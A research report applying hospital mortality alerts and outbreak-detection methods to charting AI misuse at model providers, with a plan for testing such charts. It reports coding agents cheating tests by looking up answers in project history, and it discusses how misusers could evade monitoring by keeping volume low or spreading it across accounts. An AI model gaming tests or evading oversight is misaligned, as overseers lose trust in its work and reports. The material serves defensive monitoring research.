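Researchers at Imperial College London built the hospital system. *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) traces it to their work for the inquiries into children's heart surgery in Bristol and into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients. They chose to count deaths because hospitals record them well and because extra deaths may be a sign of many less serious failures.

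The system covers 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, such as sepsis and bypass surgery, in about 135 hospital trusts (each one hospital or several under the same management), which makes about 16,470 series. Each series has a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart of the kind Steiner and colleagues devised. The team sets each threshold so that a series has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months, which corresponds to an ARL of about 1,000 years. The invented provider's limit of two false alarms a week required an ARL of only 50 years per chart.

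*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts from April 2007 to October 2016. The Care Quality Commission, England's health-care regulator, received all of them, and the trusts received 654. The Imperial team withheld the rest from the trusts, usually because it expected fewer than five deaths in the series or because the trust had received an alert for the same condition in the previous nine months.

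The best-known success came in the first eight months, when one trust, Mid Staffordshire, had six alerts for different conditions and procedures. The charts were designed so that a trust with 122 of them would have a false alarm about once in eight years. The alerts helped trigger an inspection that found "appalling" failures in emergency care, and a public inquiry followed.

Across the whole country, the design should produce about 16 false alarms a year (16,470 × 0.001). The system produced about 90 alerts a year, so if that estimate is right, more than 80% of them were real. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, made the same calculation for 2011–2013 and found that chance could explain 49 of 255 alerts, or 19%. They warn that this figure may be too low, because it assumes that every trust has the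 same underlying mortality once the model has allowed for its patients' risks.

Even a small departure from that assumption can cause many more false alarms. For example, a series might have 23 expected deaths a year, the average among those that alerted, and a chart tuned to detect a doubling of the death rate. If the true rate is always 20% above the model's prediction, perhaps because the hospital's patients are sicker than its records show, the chance of an alarm in any one year rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If one series in ten were like this, those series alone would produce more than 30 alerts a year without any change in care.

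The number of alerts also overstates the number of separate problems. Of the 860 alerts, 317 had another alert for the same trust and condition within 12 months.

### What the investigations found

Cecil and colleagues followed up 204 alerts from 2011–2013 in the regulator's files. The regulator closed 50 of these cases without pursuing them and asked trusts to investigate the other 154. The trusts mostly did this by having their own staff reread patients' notes. They gave these explanations:

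| Explanation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 51 | 33% |
| Both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Coding only | 22 | 14% |
| Neither (unusual patients, or no improvement needed) | 20 | 13% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Overall, trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of cases, and in 50% they found problems with coding, the diagnosis and procedure labels that hospitals attach to each stay. They thought the failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes in 25% of cases.

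The 69% is hard to interpret because nobody reviewed notes in the same way at trusts that had no alert, and staff who know that an alarm has gone off will look harder for faults. Cecil and colleagues cite earlier research that judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Trusts typically reviewed 24 patients per alert. If 5% of deaths are avoidable everywhere, a random batch of 24 deaths will include at least one avoidable death 71% of the time. "Care that could be improved" is a much easier standard than an avoidable death, so investigators might have reported a figure like 69% even if the alerts had picked hospitals at random.

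Trusts that alerted twice for the same condition found problems in care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for single alerts. This is another reason to doubt that alerts reflect lasting problems, because if they did, trusts with repeated alerts should have found problems more often. The regulator was also less likely to pursue an alert if the trust had already had one for that condition within a year.

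Aylin and colleagues did compare trusts with and without alerts on other measures. Between 2011 and 2013, bed occupancy was 2.3 percentage points higher in trusts with alerts. These trusts also had fewer nurses per bed, less satisfied patients and trainees, and more financial deficits. This is better evidence that the alerts reflected real problems, though overcrowding at a hospital doesn't prove that its sepsis alert was correct.

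In a survey answered by 78 of the trusts, respondents were positive about almost every aspect of the system and willing to spend staff time on alerts. The average response was slightly negative only on whether alerts were valid and reliable signals of problems in care.

The system was also slow. The median time from a chart crossing its threshold to the trust receiving the letter was 15 weeks, and the regulator typically closed the case 23 weeks after the letter. If the chart had signalled a week earlier, it would have made little difference to a process that took about nine months.

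### Did the alerts reduce deaths?

In their second study, Cecil and colleagues compared mortality before and after 172 alerts at 93 trusts, using an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it. The ratio of actual to expected deaths rose by 5% a month in the year before an alert. It fell by an estimated 61% over the nine months after the alert, and then declined slowly, though the slow decline was not statistically significant. Mortality was back at about the expected level within 18 months.

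The average monthly deaths that they report give a clearer picture:

| Months before or after the alert | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last quarter before | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 1–3 after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 4–6 after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| 7–9 after | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| 10–12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

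The ratio fell 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The 61% seems to come from assuming that mortality would otherwise have kept rising as before. Another nine months of 5% monthly rises would have taken the ratio to about 2.9, and 1.14 is 61% below that. But there is little reason to expect the rise to have continued, since the analysis starts from series that had just had a run of bad months.

A chart raises its alarm after unusually high counts, and the next counts are usually closer to normal even if nobody acts, an effect called regression to the mean. In the ten-day example, the invented provider's CUSUM raised its alarm on a day with 133 flags, when the true average was 120, so we would expect about 10% fewer flags the next day even if the provider did nothing.

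The timing also suggests that the letters did not cause most of the fall. About two-thirds of the excess had disappeared within three months, but letters took at least 13 weeks to arrive. Some trusts may have acted before the letter came because they were watching their own figures. About 70% of acute trusts used a commercial version of the same charts, and the researchers' visits to hospitals suggested that some had already started work. The study can't separate early action from regression to the mean because it has no comparison group.

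The months after the alert are still informative because they didn't help trigger it. If every alert had been due to chance in a hospital with normal mortality, the ratio should have dropped to about 1 immediately, but it stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 for nine months. The alerting series therefore had more deaths than the model predicted, though the excess was 20–30% rather than the 89% seen just before the alert. Poor care could explain this excess, and so could patients whose illnesses the model doesn't fully capture.

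### Charts in single hospitals

Some health-care studies have used charts that detect rises sooner but give far more false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, ran two charts on past data from a year of births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, one for first-time mothers and one for other mothers. The charts tracked how many babies had a low Apgar score, a measure of a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. The hospital's rate of low scores had been 0.44% in 2001–2004, and both charts were tuned to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

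Each chart signalled twice among the 4,028 births of 2005, usually after only four to seven babies with low scores. The rate for the year was 0.67%, or 27 babies, about ten more than expected. But the thresholds were low, with an ARL of 1,730 births on one chart and 3,500 on the other. In a year with no change, the two charts together would give one or two false alarms, so four alarms are suggestive but not conclusive.

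Work on German hospitals shows that charts can perform very badly on small series. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set thresholds by simulation for hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. For each size, they generated 100,000 series with no underlying change, recorded the highest CUSUM value in each, and chose a threshold that only 0.1% to 5% of these values exceeded.

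At the largest hospitals, a chart tracking long waits for hip-fracture surgery, a common failure, detected a tripling of the odds within the year more than 99% of the time. Most of the other charts had little power, and at small hospitals most simulated deteriorations passed without an alarm. On one chart for a rare complication in premature babies, a single case triggered an alarm, so the false-alarm rate was about 15% whatever target the researchers set. The invented provider's smallest segments have the same problem.

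### Checking 3,303 organisms every week

The outbreak detection system in England and Wales has even sparser series. Laboratories report the organisms they identify in patients' samples, and every weekend a program compares the week's counts with past ones. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, found 3,303 types of organism in 20 years of reports. Half never appeared more than once in any week, while *Chlamydia trachomatis* averaged about 1,500 reports a week.

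Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996) designed one method for all of these series. For each organism, it works roughly like this:

1. It takes the counts from a seven-week window around the same time of year in each of the last five years, which gives about 35 weeks.
2. It fits a regression that predicts this week's count, with a trend if the data show one, and estimates how overdispersed the counts are.
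3. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't raise the baseline.
4. It sets a threshold that an ordinary week should exceed about 0.5% of the time.
5. It calculates an exceedance score, (count − expected) / (threshold − expected), and flags the organism if the score is at least 1.

If the expected count is 10 cases, the threshold is 18 and the actual count is 22, the score is (22 − 10)/(18 − 10) = 1.5. Staff get a list with the highest scores first, typically about 20 organisms a week. The program never flags an organism with fewer than five cases in the last four weeks. Unlike a CUSUM, it tests each week separately, so it is closer to a Shewhart chart with a seasonal baseline.

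The list backs up local investigators. It is most useful for finding outbreaks spread so thinly across the country that no local team notices them. Enki and colleagues give four salmonella outbreaks between 2009 and 2012 as examples. Charting a provider's total as well as its segments is useful for the same reason.

### How far the revision cut false alarms

By 2012 the method was raising too many false alarms. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) identified two main causes. The method used too few baseline weeks, so its estimates were unstable. It also reduced the weight of any past week more than about one standard deviation above its expected count. Roughly one ordinary week in six is that high, so the method was discounting normal variation and setting its thresholds too low.

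Their revision uses every week of the past five years and divides the year into ten periods to account for seasons. It always includes a trend, and it reduces the weight only of much more extreme weeks, which in the version now in routine use are those beyond 2.58 standard deviations. The alarm threshold comes from the negative binomial distribution instead of the normal.

Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the old and new methods. The difficulty was that nobody knows exactly when past outbreaks began and ended. They therefore split each real series into a baseline and a set of unusually high counts, moved the high counts forward by a year, and added the two back together. This gave them realistic series with outbreaks at known dates. On the 959 organisms common enough to be worth testing,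 the results were:

| Method | Weeks without an outbreak that it flagged | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revised, negative binomial | 0.76% | 51% |
| Revised, normal approximation | 0.87% | 53% |

Across 959 organisms, that means 7 or 8 false flags a week instead of about 16. The revised methods also missed a few more outbreaks, and the average delay in detecting outbreaks of 11 weeks or more rose from 1.3 weeks to more than 2.4. A score combining false alarms and missed outbreaks favoured the revised methods. The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low for all three methods, because the researchers treated every count well above the baseline as a real outbreak, and some of those counts must have been due to chance.

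Other studies also suggest that the seasonal baseline matters most. In *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, which used data from Ethiopia, methods with a very short baseline detected most outbreaks but didn't distinguish them from the normal seasonal increase. Versions of Farrington's method that allowed for seasons had far fewer false alerts. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* tested a negative binomial CUSUM on data for an Australian mosquito-borne virus. The CUSUM signalled every year at the start of the season. Removing the seasonal pattern stopped this but produced many short signals.

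CUSUM charts were not always the best method even when seasons were not the problem. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm*, a test on infections caught in hospitals, a negative binomial CUSUM detected five of seven isolated outbreaks, while five other methods detected all seven. However, one of those five, Farrington's method, gave too many false alarms in several series where infections were always present.

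### When a new test arrived

Covid had no five-year history, so England's health agency had to change the method. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe a daily version for 316 local areas. It adjusted for the day of the week and used a 42-day baseline that excluded the latest 14 days.

The agency rated each area red, amber or green. An area was red if cases exceeded the 99% threshold on at least two of the last 14 days, or exceeded the expected number on at least 12 of them. If the model were exact and the days independent, about 1.5% of areas, or four or five of the 316, would be red by chance on any given day. The agency used the ratings to decide which areas to give extra testing and contact tracing, but it couldn't measure how many ratings were correct because it had no independent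 record of when cases had really risen.

At first the method charted positive tests as a share of all tests. In March 2021, schools began testing pupils regularly with rapid home kits, and the number of negative results jumped. A week or so later testing fell, the share of positives rose, and many more areas turned red. Simms and colleagues attribute the extra red ratings to the change in testing, and switched to charting the number of cases alone.

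A product launch could do the same to an AI provider's flag rate. The extra harmless conversations would lower the rate for a few weeks, and if the baseline came from those weeks, the return to normal would look like a rise in misuse. Charting the number of flags alone would work only while traffic stayed steady. It seems better to plot the numbers of flags and conversations separately beside the rate, so that staff can see which one changed.

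### What carries over to AI logs

The health systems faced the same sparse data that a provider would, and they handled it partly by ignoring the rarest series. A rule that ignores any series with fewer than five events in four weeks would exclude all but about three of the invented provider's 4,000 smallest segments in an ordinary month. If misuse in one of these segments doubled, it would usually still fall below the threshold, while a tenfold rise would usually reach it. This seems a sensible compromise as long as a few very dangerous categories are exempt, just as public-health staff exempt diseases where a single case matters.

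Changing definitions are also a problem for both hospitals and AI providers. A death is easy to count, but half the investigated hospital alerts involved the labels used to assign deaths to a series or to estimate the patient's risk. A provider's prompt categories are newer than diagnosis codes and change more often, so it should expect to resolve many of its alarms by correcting a label.

Reviewers are scarce in both settings. None of the health systems relied on a sophisticated correction for multiple testing. Imperial used a very high threshold on every chart, which amounts to accepting about 16 false alarms a year, and then withheld repeat alerts. The outbreak system used an ordinary threshold and ranked the results. A provider could start with either approach.

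Some of the differences make the provider's task harder. Salmonella doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection, but a spammer whose accounts keep getting banned will reword the prompts until the classifier misses them, and the chart will then wrongly show an improvement. Hospitals have some reason to make their figures look better, and most of those studied changed some records after an alert. But in the two conditions that Aylin and colleagues checked, the changes slightly raised the mortality ratio.

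Flags are also much weaker evidence than deaths. In the earlier example, 100 of the classifier's 145 daily flags were false. A hospital that gets an alert knows that the patients died and has to find out why, but a provider first has to find out whether there was any extra harm.

The other problem is deciding who should act on an alarm. The Imperial team writes to a trust's chief executive, who can change how the hospital treats sepsis. No one is in charge of a subgroup such as "free accounts in Brazil", so the AI provider's own staff have to find both the cause and the remedy.

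The provider does have two advantages over the health services. Its counts are available the same day, so it can avoid most of the 15 weeks that hospital letters took. It can also add the comparison that the hospital evaluations lacked, with little extra work. For every segment that raises an alarm, staff could review equal numbers of conversations from that segment and from a similar one that didn't, without knowing which segment raised the alarm.

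## Would rate charts catch the misuse that AI providers report, and how could that be tested?

AI providers mostly find misuse one case at a time. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) started from a lead from WhatsApp, and the one in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started from some AI-generated social media posts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's work for hacked companies as well as on activity in its Gemini models.

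Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, explains how the company found each of nine influence operations. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of them, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner mercenaries and one from OpenAI. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detections and investigations, and the report doesn't mention a rising count as the first clue in any of them.

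In one of the biology cases, somebody asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. A classifier blocked the request, and that single block led to an investigation that uncovered a platform serving dozens of researchers. With harm that serious, a provider should look into the first flag rather than wait for a chart to signal a rise.

### Which of the reported cases would move a chart?

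Anthropic warns that its cases aren't typical misuse but the most notable and novel activity it has found. It describes a few dozen operations, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone. So the share of these cases that a chart would catch is a poor guide to the share of all misuse. They are still useful for working out what kind of misuse moves a count. Here are seven of them:

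| Case | Reported scale | Chart most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba copying Claude's reasoning | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, over 3,500 accounts | Volume, perhaps even the total |
| Moonshot passing its customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, 5,380 accounts | Volume by country |
| Dating apps with AI personas | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Volume of role-play |
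| Fake news in Bengali | At least 1,500 headlines, 29 accounts | Flags in a narrow segment |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets, one account | Probably none |
| Propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily output, one account | Probably none |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | One subscriber | None |

The first case is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It doesn't give its total traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how far the total rose, but 3 million exchanges a day on similar tasks would surely show up in a chart of volume by topic. Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts to extract its models, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a report from 30 September 2026 on a coordinated distillation campaign.

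At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, so a simple limit per account might have caught them too. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, is a better case for charts. Its 5,380 accounts averaged under six requests a day each, too few for any single account to stand out. But most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so volume charts for those two countries might have shown most of the 30,000 extra requests a day.

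A Chinese studio's dating apps would have shown up on a chart of usage volume but not on a chart of flags. The studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged about 170,000 messages a day with people who thought they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Role-play volume would have jumped, but the launch of an honest companion app would have caused the same jump, so staff would still have had to discover that the customers didn't know they were talking to an AI.

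The Bengali operation used 29 accounts, but its volume was small. The operator's program produced headlines 15 at a time, so 1,500 headlines is only 100 batches, or three or four per account. If the operator ran those batches over a month and the classifier flagged every one, the invented provider would get about 3 extra flags a day. With thresholds corrected for all 5,166 series, the chart of the total would take about eight months to detect a rise of that size, while the chart of the narrowest segment would take two or three days. Charts of small segments seem most useful for cases like this. Claude's real segments are presumably busier than the invented ones, which would slow detection.

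In five of the nine influence operations, Anthropic removed just one account. The mismatch between volume and harm is most extreme in the Malian case, where one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Most of that work would have looked like software engineering, and one more programmer would not noticeably change any count on a chart.

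Serious operations can also produce hardly any text that a classifier would flag. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian network that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. A propaganda classifier would have flagged little of this activity. OpenAI nevertheless put the operation in Category 5 for its impact, the first it had disrupted at that level.

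Whether rate charts would catch some cases depends on how the provider defines its segments. OpenAI found that the Cambodian scam network behind the WhatsApp lead ran investment, romance and gambling schemes and impersonated the police. A provider that charts each kind of fraud separately would split this network's activity across four charts. A chart for Cambodia would keep it together, as long as the accounts were labeled with the right country.

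Threat reports also leave out the kind of misuse that suits charts best, in which many unconnected people do the same thing at once. Investigators write about a particular actor, with a location, a method and preferably a name. If forty strangers try the same phishing recipe on the same day, there is no single actor to write about, so we can't tell from threat reports how common this kind of misuse is.

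### A rise that Anthropic measured afterwards

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to measuring a rate. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings of the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

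They calculated this after the year was over, but a chart could have shown the rise sooner. The accounts arrived at about 16 a week. If staff had scored each one as it came in, and the share had jumped all at once, a CUSUM tuned to the rise would have gained an average of 0.107 per account and reached its threshold of 6.9 after about 65 accounts, or four weeks. False alarms would have come at least 1,000 accounts apart, which is more than a year. If the share rose gradually, the chart would have taken longer, but it could still have given Anthropic months of warning.

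That assumes the scores measured the same thing all year. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail about the techniques used, so the share could change if investigators wrote up their cases more or less thoroughly. The share describes the mix of banned accounts, not how much of Claude's traffic is malicious. If Anthropic had banned twice as many low-risk beginners in the second half of the year, the share would have fallen even if the number of dangerous actors had stayed the same.

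The study will make later figures harder to compare, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk actors. This should raise those actors' share of future bans even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

Guru and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on volume. The highest-risk actors are not always the most prolific, and they often use an ordinary number of techniques. The spies in a November 2025 case got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more. The spies stood out for how they got Claude to carry out the stages of an attack by itself. A provider could chart a marker of serious activity instead of all flags. One such marker is using Claude to move from one machine to another inside a hacked network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts did this, and their average score was 56.4, nearly ten points above the mean.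 But 54 a year is about one a week, so a chart would take months to detect a doubling.

Anthropic could turn another of its counts into a series. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated the search every month and the average stayed at 35, the upper three-sigma limit would be about 53. Many projects would appear in several consecutive months, so the counts wouldn't be independent, and counting only new projects would be better.

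OpenAI and Google don't seem to have reported a comparable change over time in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) presents case studies, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters of accounts. Reports like these can show that a kind of abuse exists, but not whether it is growing.

### What if the people being counted adapt?

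People who know about the charts can stay below the alarm thresholds by keeping their volume of misuse low or spreading it over many accounts, and a skilled group will probably do both.

A chart counts all of a segment's flags together, so it can still detect misuse spread over many accounts, which reviews of individual accounts miss. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that pooling evidence across accounts detects misuse earlier than judging each conversation alone, though the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

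Someone can evade the chart by keeping volume low, but that rules out some kinds of misuse. In a segment that averages 1 flag a day, with a chart tuned to detect a doubling, one extra flag every three days stays below the break-even count and could continue for years. That adds about 120 flagged conversations a year, too few for a spam campaign or for distillation. It may be enough for somebody designing a weapon, and the Malian consultant wouldn't have had to change anything to escape detection. So the objection applies mainly to misuse whose harm doesn't depend on volume.

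Plenty of people who misuse AI also don't adapt to avoid detection, because they don't think of themselves as hiding. Teenagers who copy a jailbreak from a video, for example, aren't trying to keep their flag rate low. Charts make sense for detecting broad shifts in this kind of misuse, alongside investigators who look for skilled groups, and it would be unfair to judge the charts by how many of those groups they catch.

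People who misuse a model can also switch to another provider. OpenAI notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and in the biology case that began with a blocked request, the platform's developer used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A falling flag rate at one provider may therefore mean only that the abuse has moved. Providers would have to compare their series to find out. They already share details of individual accounts and operations, so sharing a few weekly counts seems like a small further step.

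Charts could still help check whether enforcement works. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A chart of volume in the affected categories would have shown a short dip and then a recovery, so Anthropic could have seen that the ban had failed without identifying the new accounts.

### Searching for unusual clusters instead

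A chart of flags can't detect misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise. *Clio* is one way to look for it, and *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is another. Hodoscope compares groups of AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task by itself. It maps summaries of their actions much as Clio maps conversations, and highlights the areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads a few examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

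The researchers applied the tool to coding tests in which some agents had cheated by looking up the correct answer in a project's history. When asked to judge one such action, Claude Opus 4.6 called it routine until the researchers gave the model more context. On one test, only 79 of 4,006 actions were lookups of this kind, but they formed a visible cluster on the map. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case after about 3 actions, compared with 29 when picking at random. Across the three tests, the tool reduced the reading needed by a factor of 6 to 23.

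A provider could compare this week's conversations with last month's, which might reveal a new fraud before anyone has written a rule for it. But the cheating made up 2% of the actions in that test, and misuse at the hypothetical provider makes up a small fraction of 1%. Zhong and colleagues also say that their highlighting isn't a statistical test. Some area will always differ most between two periods, so the tool would give the reviewer something to read every week, with no limit on the rate of false alarms.

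### Public-health methods on public incident data

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to monitor AI harm from outside the companies, using the AI Incident Database. This public collection is based on media reports and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The researchers wanted to sort each kind of harm into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies do for epidemics.

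A count of incidents needs a denominator, as a count of flags does. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles driven autonomously in California, which companies have to report to the state. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles seemed to fall, although the fall could have been chance. No such figure exists for deepfakes, so they counted the stars, or bookmarks, users had given eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every two years. This measures interest in the software more than use of it, and they say the results describe reporting relative to the tools available, not risk.

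They also corrected for reporting delays by estimating how long reports usually take and scaling up the recent counts to match. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in reports, so the uncorrected counts for the latest months are always too low. AI providers would need a similar correction for confirmed flags. If staff have reviewed 60% of yesterday's flags and confirmed 27 of them, the best estimate for the full day is 45. Without the correction, every chart of confirmed flags would seem to fall over the most recent days.

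For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues also adjusted for media attention, using Google searches for the word. They then used several statistical models to find the points where the level of risk changed.

Abraham and colleagues had a rare chance to check their results for self-driving cars, because California makes companies report every collision. The phases they got from media-reported incidents matched those from the official record in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. They therefore concluded that models alone are inadequate, and that experts who know the technology should decide the phase, using the models as one input.

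Their evidence for the experts is weaker than their evidence against the models. They read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points, including the robotaxi company Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023. The turning points agreed well with the official record, but they already knew what had happened in the industry when they picked them. A panel identifying the phase at the time might have done much worse.

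The deepfake series shows that a Shewhart chart can miss a small, sustained rise. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed about 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline for 43 months, but no month crossed the control limit at two standard deviations. If the monthly values were independent and normally distributed, a CUSUM tuned to that rise, with a false alarm about every 100 months, would have taken about 18 months on average to detect it.

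*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that public incident counts depend on how often people report incidents and how widely they use the system, as well as on how often each use causes harm. Its example is chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The database had 2 matching entries for 2024, covering 2 cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of that jump presumably comes from three entries that each summarise many cases, one of which reports an OpenAI statement about its users. A company that publishes an honest estimate can therefore make its technology look thousands of times more dangerous than it did the year before.

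Providers are in a better position because they know how many conversations they have and don't depend on journalists to notice misuse. But the self-driving result is still a warning for them. The models failed even after careful corrections, and the researchers could tell only because there was an independent record to compare with. A provider that charts flags would have to create such a record itself.

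### A fair test on provider logs

No published trial of control charts on AI misuse logs seems to exist, and Mengesha and colleagues say there are no validated methods at all for monitoring AI systems after deployment. The best place to start would be a provider's own history. With two years of daily counts, a test could go like this:

1. The test team uses the first year to set baselines and thresholds.
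2. Investigators list the known incidents of the second year. For each one they record the first harmful conversation, the day somebody found it, and the segments it affected.
3. Before anyone runs a method on the second year, the team writes down every threshold. Each method gets the same budget, such as two false alarms a week.
4. The team replays the second year one day at a time. On each day, the charts use only the counts, categories and classifier that existed then.
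5. The team compares the alarms with the list of incidents.

Fixing the thresholds in advance matters because it's easy to find one that works on data you have already seen. In the ten-day example at the start of this report, an alarm that goes off above 115 flags catches the rise on day 6, the first possible day, with no false alarm before it. But in the long run, the same limit would give a false alarm about every 16 days.

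The methods need a common false-alarm budget because their detection delays can't be compared fairly unless their false-alarm rates are the same. The rate also has to be high enough to check. At two false alarms a week, a method should give about 52, give or take 14, in half a year without known incidents. That is enough to notice if it gives twice as many as it should. Two years of data would be too little to check a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 days.

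A ban can hide how long the chart would have taken to raise an alarm. If staff banned a spam ring 12 days after it started, and the CUSUM would have reached its threshold on day 15 without the ban, the flags in the replay stop on day 12 and so the alarm never comes. The team should record this as a delay of more than 12 days, not as a miss. Medical researchers have standard methods for handling such data, because some patients leave a trial before their outcomes are known.

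The list of incidents is also incomplete, because it contains only what the provider's existing methods found. If a chart detected a real rise that those methods had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm. The team would therefore have to check unexplained alarms with a blind review, which the hospital evaluations lacked.

Most providers would probably also have too few incidents with reliable dates to compare methods. To tell a method that detects 80% of rises within two weeks from one that detects 60%, a test needs about 80 rises per method, or somewhat fewer if both methods are tested on the same rises.

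### Adding artificial rises

Researchers can get around the shortage by adding artificial rises to real data on known dates. They could do this without a provider's help by using WildChat, a public dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations from roughly a year, with dates and countries. But WildChat is small. It averages about 2,700 conversations a day, so a flag rate of 0.1% would produce 2.7 flags a day, about as many as a single prompt category at the invented provider. Researchers could use it to test whether the charts work despite variation from weekends, news and users' habits, but not whether a provider can run 5,166 of them.

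The artificial rises should include the awkward kinds as well as the simple doubling that every chart handles well:

- a burst that lasts one day
- a slow rise over three months
- a tenfold rise in one tiny segment
- a small rise spread over thirty unrelated segments
- a harmless change, such as a product launch or a new classifier, which ought not to raise an alarm

Real misuse rarely follows such neat patterns. A provider could copy the daily counts from a real incident and add them to the counts for another month or country, much as the English researchers moved real outbreaks forward by a year. The test would use only counts, so nobody would have to handle or publish harmful text.

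A test on counts assumes that the classifier works, though. To test the whole system, researchers would add conversations instead and let the classifier decide which to flag. But if a model writes those conversations from the same policy that the classifier applies, the classifier will probably catch nearly all of them, and every method will seem to detect rises in misuse faster than it really does.

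### What to measure, and against which rivals?

Delay and false alarms per week are easy to count, but whether a method names the right segment is harder to score. If misuse rises only among free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy, an alarm for Brazil isn't wrong, but it leaves staff with more to read. Zhong and colleagues' measure, the number of items a reviewer reads before the first confirmed problem, suits this well. Say the rise adds 2 flags a day. A reviewer reading that day's flags in random order would need about 3 to reach the first new one if the alarm named Brazil, and about 34 if it named only the total. If it named the exact segment, the first flag would nearly always be a new one.

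Charts also need to beat simpler rules, such as raising an alarm whenever a week's flags reach a fixed number. One of the invented provider's prompt categories averages 17.5 flags a week. If its alarm is set at 34 flags, chance alone triggers it less than once in 3,000 weeks, which is within the category's equal share of a budget of two false alarms a week. If misuse doubles at the start of a week, this rule takes about 12 days on average to detect it, while a CUSUM with the same budget takes eight or nine. Detecting the rise a few days sooner might not justify a system that fewer people understand, although the gap should be larger for small rises that build up over weeks.

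The test should also include clustering. Because clustering doesn't produce alarms in the same sense as charts, the methods should be compared by staff time. Reviewers spend the same 20 hours a week on each method, and the team counts how many of the added rises they find and how soon. The third comparison is with the provider's investigators, and the list of incidents already gives the day somebody found each one. Even a chart that is always right doesn't add much if it signals a week after the investigators find the problem.

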